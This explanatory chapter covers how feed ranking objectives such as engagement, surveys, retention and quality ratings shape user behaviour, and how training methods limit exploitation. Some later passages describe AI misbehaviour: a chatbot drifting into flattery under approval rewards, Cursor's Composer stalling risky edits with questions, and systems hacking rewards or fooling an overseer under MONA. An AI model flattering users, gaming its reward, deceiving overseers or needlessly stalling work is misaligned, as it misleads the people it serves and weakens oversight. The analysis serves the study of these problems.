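All these experiments change the feeds of a small number of users without changing the supply of posts. But publishers and politicians also learn from engagement. They can see which of their posts spread, and they produce more like them.

The best-known example is Facebook's change of ranking in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading and watching. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable. Facebook was therefore trying to replace a poor proxy with a better one.

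In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, to describe how Facebook's ranking system had worked out. Facebook gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without comment and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the people were. With those weights, a post with 100 likes and no comments scores 100, while a post with ten likes and five long, furious comments scores 160. The formula couldn't distinguish a conversation between friends from an argument, much as X's heavy weight on replies may fail to distinguish interest from anger.

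According to the newspaper, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the system was rewarding divisive posts and pressuring his staff to make them. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed this to the new ranking.

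This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because publishers and political parties used the measure to pursue their own aims. Comments may have been a fair sign of a worthwhile exchange before 2018, when nobody was writing posts to earn 30 points a comment. Once the points were in place, the people writing posts could learn that outrage raised a post's ranking, even if Facebook's software had not been trained to find this out.

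Facebook disputed the larger conclusion. A spokesman told the newspaper that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. In 2020 the company had already reduced the boost for posts about politics and health that it predicted people would reshare, and in August 2021 it announced that predicted comments and shares would count for less in ranking political posts.

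The evidence for the harm is mostly testimony. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, and there was no comparison group of parties under the old ranking. The 80% figure is one team's estimate about itself. The complaints are credible because they came from organisations that were watching their own numbers closely and that reported the same incentive independently of each other.

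If the complaints are right, experiments that randomise individual users will miss part of the effect, because someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that a party wrote to do well in ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues make this point about their own comparison. If people on Twitter had already learned to write the angry tweets that its ranking rewards, those tweets would appear in the chronological timeline too, and the difference between the timelines would understate the ranking's effect. Measuring the full effect would require changing the ranking for a whole community, including the people who write for it, and comparing that community with others that kept the old ranking.

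## Do people use these systems more than they want to, and can they push back?

People lose by their own standards when they use a product for longer than they would have chosen in advance. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), a review of tools for limiting screen time, cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their phones. Some people may say this only because they think they should, so a better test is to give people a way to cut down and see whether they use it.

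### Payments and time limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran this test on about 2,000 American adults. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 fewer over the three weeks after that. Cutting back had made it easier to keep use down, an effect economists call *habit formation*.

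The researchers also let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide before they felt tempted. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app, and the user usually couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature. People who already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to pay for a feature that locks them out of their apps.

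Participants correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their later use, but they mostly did not plan around it. People who fully plan ahead would start cutting down as soon as the researchers announced the payments, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants made only 12% of the early reduction that the researchers' model predicts for such people. The control group also kept underestimating its future use, by about six minutes a day.

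### Where the figure of 31% comes from

The 22-minute drop probably understates the problem, because habits take longer than 12 weeks to wear off. Suppose each extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds half a minute in the next. If weak self-control directly adds 22 minutes a day, habit adds another 11, then 5.5, and so on, and the total approaches 44. Using a more detailed model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would have used the apps 48 minutes (31%) less each day without self-control problems.

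This estimate assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If they removed only some, the true figure is higher. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade, and it comes from volunteers during the early months of the pandemic. The surveys guided people to set limits that matched their ideal use, so adding the feature to a phone without that guidance would probably have a smaller effect.

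The effect of self-control problems on use varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that these problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

People can overuse a product and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay.

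Cutting down made people feel only slightly better. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and there was no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Quitting temporarily had similar effects. In a 2020 study by Allcott and others, deactivating Facebook for four weeks raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

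### Users who would pay to remove the product

A person who quits alone loses touch with whatever her friends are doing on the platform. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, separated this loss from the value of the platform itself. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need, or would pay, for TikTok or Instagram to be off for four weeks:

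| Who deactivates | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| The student, while others on campus also get offers to deactivate | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Every participant on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers could later make them a random offer and use their answers to decide whether they got it. A student who asked for $60 but would have accepted $40 could miss out on a $50 offer.

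These seemingly contradictory answers make sense if other people's use of a platform makes it worse to be off it. Suppose a student rates her social life at 6 if Instagram doesn't exist, 4 if everyone uses it, and 2 if everyone but her uses it. Even with perfect self-control, she would join because 4 is better than 2, although she would prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap". Among users who wanted the platform gone but stayed, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

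The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, compared with 46% of Instagram users, so most Instagram users were not in a trap by this measure. But when asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of Instagram users. A four-week break shared with classmates may appeal to people who wouldn't want to abolish an app for good. Only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

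The trap weakens the argument that dissatisfied users would leave. In the model of impulsive and reflective choice, a user stays away when a visit is worth less to her than the alternative. But a popular platform can make the alternative worse, and so keep people who would be better off if the platform had never existed.

Users don't have to leave friends behind when they quit an AI companion, so this kind of trap probably matters less there. Self-control problems could matter just as much. Researchers could test that by offering users a daily limit on the chatbot and counting how many accept it.

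### The dispute over "addiction"

Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, and Allcott and colleagues found both. Clinicians usually also look for serious harm or impairment. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, also includes gaming disorder. Neither lists social media addiction, though Potenza says in *Online Behavioral Addictions* (2025) that problematic use might fit the ICD-11's category for other addictive behaviours.

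Clinicians disagree about when to call social media use an addiction. In Scientific American's *Is social media addictive?*, Bradley Zicherman, who treats young patients at Stanford, says that social media addiction is a real condition. Jenny Radesky of the American Academy of Pediatrics regards addictive use as the severe end of "problematic" use. In Your Local Epidemiologist's *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* (2026), the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi accepts that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for most users. She notes that sceptics object to the reliance on self-reports and the lack of replication, and point out that many heavy users function well.

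Questionnaires can also count enthusiasm as a sign of addiction. Many use six criteria adapted from research on other addictions: thinking about the activity a lot, wanting more of it, using it to change one's mood, failing to cut down, feeling bad without it, and conflict with other parts of life. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, gave two such questionnaires to 2,761 adolescents in Spain. The last four criteria were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, but the first two were associated with less. A teenager who looks forward all day to messages from her friends could therefore get a higher addiction score for something that is going well. The survey can't show what causes what, but it suggests that a single total score can mislead.

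Estimates of how many people have a problem range from 3.5% to 25% because there are no agreed criteria, according to *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*. People also tend to overestimate their own addiction. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 American adults who use Instagram and concluded that habit, not addiction, drives most excessive use, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction* reports that 18% at least partly agreed that they were addicted, while about 2% had symptoms of possible addiction. Ahene's *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* reports that frequency of use alone did not determine who was at risk.

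The 2% and the 31% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can scroll for 40 minutes longer than she meant to every night without having a disorder.

### How users train their feeds

Users also try to influence the software. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people change their behaviour to get better recommendations. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time.

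People in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second. The second group also used the like and dislike buttons less than people who received no information. The second group's instructions hadn't mentioned the buttons, so it seems unlikely that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to get better music later. One participant gave a thumbs up to a Blink-182 song they hated to get more punk. Others reported using private browsing or separate accounts to keep a passing interest out of their recommendations.

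About 47% of participants described doing something like this on real platforms. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times and its results varied widely. Nearly 60% of the TikTok users surveyed for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) said they actively curated their feeds.

Engagement is harder to interpret when users try to correct the system. If a new ranking system shows people worse songs, they may press "like" more often on the few good ones to improve its recommendations. An A/B test would record the extra likes as a success.

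Users who behave strategically can also miss out on things they enjoy, even when the company's goals match theirs. Haupt and colleagues model a system that watches what a new user chooses, then decides what to recommend. Suppose a jazz fan also enjoys pop hits. If she skips a hit, she loses 1 unit of enjoyment but raises the chance that the system recognises her as a jazz fan from 50% to 80%. If being recognised is worth 10 units to her later, skipping gains her 3 units on average and loses her 1, so she avoids music she likes. Haupt and colleagues suggest telling users that universally popular items won't affect their recommendations, so that people with unusual tastes can enjoy them freely.

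### Do the controls work?

The music experiment shows that people try to steer, but it can't show whether steering works, because the player didn't use their behaviour to choose the next song. YouTube's sidebar did respond quickly when automated accounts with far-right histories switched to moderate news. But those accounts followed a script, so they didn't have to resist the old videos as a person trying to stop seeing them would.

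A "not interested" button is easier for her to use, because she can watch a tempting video and still say that she doesn't want more like it. How much this helps depends on the weight the company gives a press compared with the minutes she has just watched. Researchers could measure the effect by giving two accounts identical histories, pressing the button on only one, and counting how many similar videos each account gets afterwards.

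Time limits work whatever the feed recommends, so users don't have to influence its recommendations. But people can usually switch them off, and Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing mostly let users override a limit at once. Few people use such tools, partly because companies bury them in menus. If a limit has no override, people may abandon it after the first emergency. Allcott and colleagues also tried making users wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit, so that temptation might pass and they could decide more calmly.

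People who can't leave these systems on their own can sometimes leave as a group. Parents who sign the American pledge *Wait Until 8th* promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school and grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

### Who has the least power to respond?

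People with weak self-control have the most to gain from retraining a feed but find it hardest to do. One TikTok user in the survey by Haupt and colleagues explained the recommendations they received by saying, "I almost always get sucked into watching them". The feed learns from such lapses. The earlier analysis of interactive alignment showed that refusing tempting videos benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and people with weak self-control find it hardest to look that far.

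Adolescents may have even less protection. Allcott and colleagues suggest that young people form habits more easily, notice their self-control problems less, and may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them. If so, they would have little interest in setting limits. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment included nobody under 18. Nesi describes a more serious problem from her research with suicidal adolescents in hospital. A few had endless feeds of posts about suicide, some of which romanticised it, though other patients used social media in unremarkable ways.

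People who don't use a platform have no way to influence it, because they can't train the feed, set a limit or threaten to leave. Yet 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to remove it from campus for four weeks, a larger share than among its users.

### Is it the ranking or the endless scroll?

None of these results measures the harm done by a learned policy. The time limits closed whole apps, including their messages, notifications and endless feeds, and also covered web browsers, which people can overuse without a ranked feed. The collective trap could also arise on a platform that showed every post in chronological order.

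Nesi says that infinite scroll and autoplay make people stay longer, and neither feature requires machine learning. Ranking separately affects how long people stay. In the 2020 experiment, people who got a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, although the rest of each app stayed the same.

Ranking and an endless feed can also reinforce each other. Suppose ranking raises the chance that a user continues after each post from 80% to 90%. With an endless feed, the average session grows from five posts to ten. If the feed stops after five posts, the average grows only from 3.4 to 4.1. Most of the increase from 3.4 posts to ten therefore requires both ranking and the endless feed.

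Learned and fixed features are also hard to separate. A daily reminder at 6 p.m. is fixed, but the systems at Facebook and LinkedIn learned when to send notifications. A company may also have kept a fixed feature such as autoplay because it won an A/B test.

Allcott and colleagues propose a distinction that applies to both kinds of feature. They call a feature addictive if people use it when it is there but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. Researchers could test this by letting people choose tomorrow's settings today, with separate switches for ranking and infinite scroll. If people turned off the scroll but kept the ranking, the learned ranking policy would be giving them something they wanted.

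## Do other objectives serve users better than engagement?

Even if people chose to keep a learned ranking, somebody would have to decide what it should optimize for. Companies have tried several alternatives to clicks and time spent, and a few have raised users' self-reported satisfaction, though the published gains are mostly small. The alternatives that companies kept usually also brought people back more often.

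### YouTube's three metrics

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to increase views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks whether or not anybody watched them. In *YouTube Now*, the company's explanation of why it was changing course, Meyerson gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. In a 2021 account of its recommendations, YouTube described someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on one video after another of fans talking about it, with each click counted as a success even though the video was not what the 'viewer wanted.

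YouTube then began to favour videos that kept people watching, and views immediately fell by 20%. The new measure counted time over the whole viewing session. Some video makers tried to game it by making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. Meyerson warned that neither trick would necessarily work, since a short video adds little watch time if the viewer then leaves, and viewers abandon a padded one halfway through.

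Meyerson took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier, but by 2021 YouTube was less sure. The engineer who wrote its account admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube had by then added a third measure, "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. Suppose a viewer finishes a ten-minute video with a 30% chance of such a rating and a five-minute video with an 80% chance. The longer video adds more watch time, but its expected valued watchtime is three minutes, compared with four for the shorter one.

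Most people never fill in the survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings. YouTube tests the model on survey answers kept out of the training data. It still uses clicks and watch time too.

### Asking viewers what they thought

Survey answers are scarce everywhere. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" under about 0.5% of the videos people watch, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training clicks and watch time would far outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues used a small set of parameters to learn from the answers, kept it largely separate from the parameters that learn from behaviour, and then trained the main ranking model towards what the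 small set had learned. In live tests, this raised Kuaishou's satisfaction measures.

Meta asks people on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. A small model predicts the answer for other videos, and the ranking modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a test on more than 10 million users, in which high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

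Those ratings come from the same sort of question whose answers the model learned to predict, so they aren't an independent check. The predictions are also rough. Of the videos that Meta's model classes as matching a person's interests, 63% do, up from 48% under an older rule. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, if a video's predicted rating is two standard deviations above average, its expected actual rating is only 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is a strong case of regressional Goodhart.

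A company can also get the answers it wants by choosing the question. Workshop participants had often found that asking people whether a post angered them gave significantly different results from asking whether it would anger others. Some wordings are too easy to agree with, so YouTube once used a scale from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

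Questions about single videos have another weakness, which better prediction can't fix. Someone might be satisfied with each of 60 short videos and still wish she had gone to bed after the tenth. Surveys about the whole experience could detect this, but their results hardly change when the ranking does. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in general wellbeing between them and a group that had kept the old version for six months. Cunningham and colleagues put typical effects on such broad measures below 0.05 standard deviations, which makes the measures nearly useless for training.

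Settings that people choose might be a better guide. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls these settings, where they exist, the most robust evidence of what users value over the long term, but notes that only a fraction of users change them. The default also has a large effect on which setting people end up with. At Meta, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left it hidden when that was the default.

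Researchers are now applying the survey approach to AI-written search summaries. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses records of how people interacted with these summaries to predict their satisfaction scores. The same limits apply, and readers may also be satisfied with a summary because they can't tell it is wrong.

### Quality ratings that overrule the viewer

YouTube concedes that some people will report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, so it gives less weight to what viewers like when recommending news and science. Trained evaluators rate videos and channels under public guidelines, with doctors helping on health topics, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgements to the rest of the site. It promotes videos that score as "authoritative" and demotes "borderline" ones, whatever their clicks, watch time or survey ratings. After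 YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching the ones it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

One might expect such rules to cost a company engagement. Cunningham and colleagues collected cases in which the cost was temporary:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
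| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality scores for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing. If YouTube had judged its demotion of tabloid videos that soon and by watch time alone, it would have rejected the change. If Facebook had judged its quality scores that soon and by activity alone, it would have had reason to remove them, most importantly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts. But these are a few cases that companies published or that leaked, so they don't establish how often improving quality eventually makes up for the engagement it loses at first.

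People can game quality scores too. Facebook has used the amount of organic traffic a website receives as a sign of quality, and a publisher could try to fake that traffic. YouTube's guidelines are public, so someone selling a quack cure can study how to make a video look authoritative. Quality ratings also replace the viewer's judgement with somebody else's. YouTube demoted both videos making claims about vaccines and celebrity gossip, but overriding the viewer's judgement is easier to defend for vaccine claims than for gossip.

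### Return visits are engagement too

Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, is the main reason companies pursue clicks and minutes. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) observes that platforms rank by engagement because it increases retention. Twitter had kept one group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

Return visits are also an engagement signal, because they are recorded user actions that the company counts as success, but measuring them over a longer period discourages clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues separate retention from engagement because opening an app is an active choice. But people also open apps out of habit or because of a notification, and many of the students who would have paid to remove TikTok from campus were using it regularly.

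Surveys can also end up serving retention. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested how well answers to three survey questions helped predict whether someone would return the next day. The model was right 78% of the time without survey answers, and 83% of the time with answers about how likely people were to return for more posts like the one they had seen. Answers about whether the video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

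Bakhshi and colleagues then adjusted the ranking using predicted answers to the winning question. A video got a boost if the predicted chance of a "likely" or "very likely" answer was above 0.76, and a penalty if it was below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The fall in complaints suggests a small but real improvement for users, though the researchers caution that two weeks is too short to establish a longer-run benefit. The question also measures expected use better than approval, because someone who feels hooked could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return.

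### Pinterest's substitutes for retention

Training directly on return visits is difficult because a visit may come days later and nobody can tell which image caused it. In their July 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a Pinterest session that predicts later use. Among people who had used the site on at most one day a week for two weeks, they tried to predict the roughly 4% who went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

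In the raw counts, almost any activity looked like a good sign. Once the counts were adjusted for how many images each person had seen, clicks and brief looks at many topics became bad signs, while saving images and moving from one related image to the next remained good ones. This is only a correlation, because someone planning a new kitchen will dig deeper and come back more often whatever Pinterest shows her.

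Pinterest turned these findings into three additional rewards and tested each on the home feed:

| Reward | Successful sessions, frequent users | Successful sessions, less active users | Time spent, frequent users | Time spent, less active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later saves, downloads and screenshots | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for images opened and quickly abandoned | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
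| Engagement with a new kind of interest | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

A session counts as "successful" if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a click. Overall, the reward for deeper sessions raised time spent in the app by 0.10% and weekly users by about 0.1%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* earlier reported a similar 0.1% gain in active users from rewarding saves that people later revisited. For a service with 500 million weekly users, a 0.1% gain is another 500,000 people.

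The first version of the penalty for abandoned images counted an image as a bad recommendation if someone opened it for less than a second and did nothing further. Results for the home feed as a whole improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement fell among less active users. The change also drew activity away from other parts of Pinterest.

A one-second rule didn't suit everyone. The chance of a later action, such as a save, rises sharply once a look lasts about one second among frequent users, but at about half a second among less active users. Wang and colleagues set a separate limit for each group at these points and retuned the penalty's weight. In a month-long test of this version, trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both groups. Because the weight changed too, the new limits may not fully explain these trends.

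For the third reward, Pinterest doubled the training weight of examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike any of their established interests, because it believes people with more interests keep coming back. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. As in the livestream example, the company gains when users acquire new tastes, so it trains its software to encourage them. The reward is the same whether or not a person who came for recipes is glad to have discovered gardening.

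Pinterest's results all measure what users did. The closest these come to showing what users thought is that they hid and reported fewer images in the test of the revised penalty.

### Charging for interruptions

A reward can also put a price on bothering people. Cursor's Tab feature suggests code as a programmer types, and she accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the software has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

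0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. More generally, a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection makes the software speak up only when p is above c. The engineers are choosing how much an interruption costs.

The version Cursor released uses a more complicated reward that also accounts for a suggestion's size. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and users would accept about 303. They would get almost the same number of useful suggestions and dismiss about 487 instead of 700.

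This is one of the clearest cases of an objective that serves users better, though acceptance is still a proxy. GitHub originally tuned its rival tool, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate and found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. The simple version of Cursor's reward can also favour short suggestions. One long suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average, while two halves with an 80% chance each earn 1.10 in total for the same code and interrupt the programmer twice.

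Penalties can also make software too cautious. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Penalties work best where people reject bad output at once. A programmer sees immediately that a suggestion is useless, but when a company records only whether people open a notification, it counts a pointless one as accepted once it is opened.

### Ranking for less hostility

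Some objectives aim at effects on society. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier that moved hostile political posts on X. The participants were 1,256 American users who installed a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them.

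For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feeds of some people, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. Afterwards they felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who got extra flagged posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer flagged posts also made people less angry while scrolling, but this effect did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

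Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the study was too small to rule out a drop in engagement large enough to matter to X. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test during and after the 2024 American election. They gave 9,386 people either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's existing ranking was not maximising the time these people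 spent there.

The effect on polarisation only just reached statistical significance, and polarisation was one of ten outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one outcome passing the same test. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes a fluke less likely.

Users, however, reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news from reputable outlets was among the best at reducing polarisation but worsened people's experience the most (by 0.068). Another ranking, which demoted insults and outrage and promoted compassion and reasoning, reduced polarisation about as much without significantly worsening people's experience. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the rankings needed more testing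 with users, or that news about the other side is "kind of a downer". Whether a benefit to the country justifies a mildly unpleasant experience for the user isn't a technical question.

Both experiments covered only people browsing on computers, and neither changed what other people posted. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform switched, because politicians and journalists would write for the new ranking. But some of them would learn to express contempt in language that the classifier rates as compassionate. Publishers found ways to exploit Facebook's points for comments, and they have not yet had the chance to do the same with these scores.

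### Weights, floors and small additions

Companies usually combine objectives by adding them up. Each candidate gets a score

s = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is a prediction, such as the chance of a save or a high survey rating, and each w is its weight. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way to choose the weights. Testing every combination would take too many long experiments, and ordinary records mislead because people who comment a lot differ from people who don't. Pinterest uses an automated search. At YouTube the weights vary even for one person, and time spent may matter more on a television than on a phone, where pressing "like" is easier, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*.

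A signal's weight is a poor guide to its influence on a ranking, because rankings depend on the differences between candidates. Suppose an earlier stage has already picked 20 videos for engagement, so their predicted engagement ranges only from 0.80 to 0.82, while their predicted satisfaction ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. With weights of 0.95 for engagement and 0.05 for satisfaction, engagement can add at most 0.019 to the difference between two videos' scores, but satisfaction can add up to 0.03, so it can decide which video comes first.

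Training makes this stronger, because a policy moves towards whatever raises the total reward most easily. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and user approval has a weight of 0.1. If one change in a chatbot's style would gain 0.01 in helpfulness and another would gain 0.3 in approval, the second adds more than three times as much reward. This is one way that adding thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward mix could have tipped it towards flattery. For the same reason, a small weight on a good signal can help a lot.

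Alternatively, a company could set a floor on predicted satisfaction, for example by excluding every video that scores below 0.6 and ranking the rest by engagement. In a weighted sum, enough watch time can make up for low satisfaction, but with a floor it can't make up for a score below 0.6. The drawbacks are that satisfaction above 0.6 doesn't improve a video's rank, and a bad video still gets in if the model overrates it.

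Pinterest instead sets its floor on engagement. It chooses weights that improve retention without lowering immediate engagement, which limits how much weight the new rewards can have. Most of these alternatives also have to pass the company's own tests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the predictions in a ranking formula from the metrics used to decide whether to launch a change, and both from company-wide goals such as daily users and revenue. If a new weight on survey answers made people happier with their evenings but less likely to open the app, a company that judged the change by daily users would remove it.

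## Which changes to the feedback loop limit exploitation, and how is it detected?

A company can keep watch time as its software's reward but change how the software learns from it. It can count fewer future minutes, keep the software close to an earlier version, or give no credit for minutes gained by changing the viewer. These methods can reduce engagement, and each relies on someone to judge what to trust or what the viewer would have wanted if the software hadn't changed them.

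### Shorter horizons

With the discount factor γ set to 0, the feed in the livestream example never steers its viewer. But a short horizon also rewards clickbait, and A/B tests or retraining can reintroduce a longer one.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes training that counts only the immediate reward, plus a bonus or penalty from an overseer who estimates how the action will affect later prospects. Suppose a misleading headline earns 0.6 now and an honest one earns 0.5. If the overseer expects the misleading headline to drive readers away and deducts 0.2, the honest one scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. Future clicks never count towards an action's reward, so training does not reward the software for finding a long, obscure route to them.

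A system trained this way can still learn to fool the overseer with a single action. The method leaves this risk in place because single-step reward hacking is easier to deal with than the multi-step kind. The overseer's forecast also determines which actions count as good. An overseer who wants more watch time next quarter might approve of steering people towards livestreams, and training would then reward that steering immediately.

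### Staying close to a trusted policy

A company can also penalise a new policy, π, for moving away from an older one that it trusts, π₀. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log[π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)] over the new policy's choices. If training maximises the reward r minus β times this divergence, the best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/β)

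Suppose the trusted version of a chatbot flatters people in 2% of its replies, and flattery earns one point more than frankness. The retrained version will flatter in about 5% of replies if the penalty weight β is 1, 53% if β is 0.25, and 99.8% if β is 0.1. The penalty also limits improvements, so a rare but much more helpful kind of reply would also stay fairly rare at β = 1.

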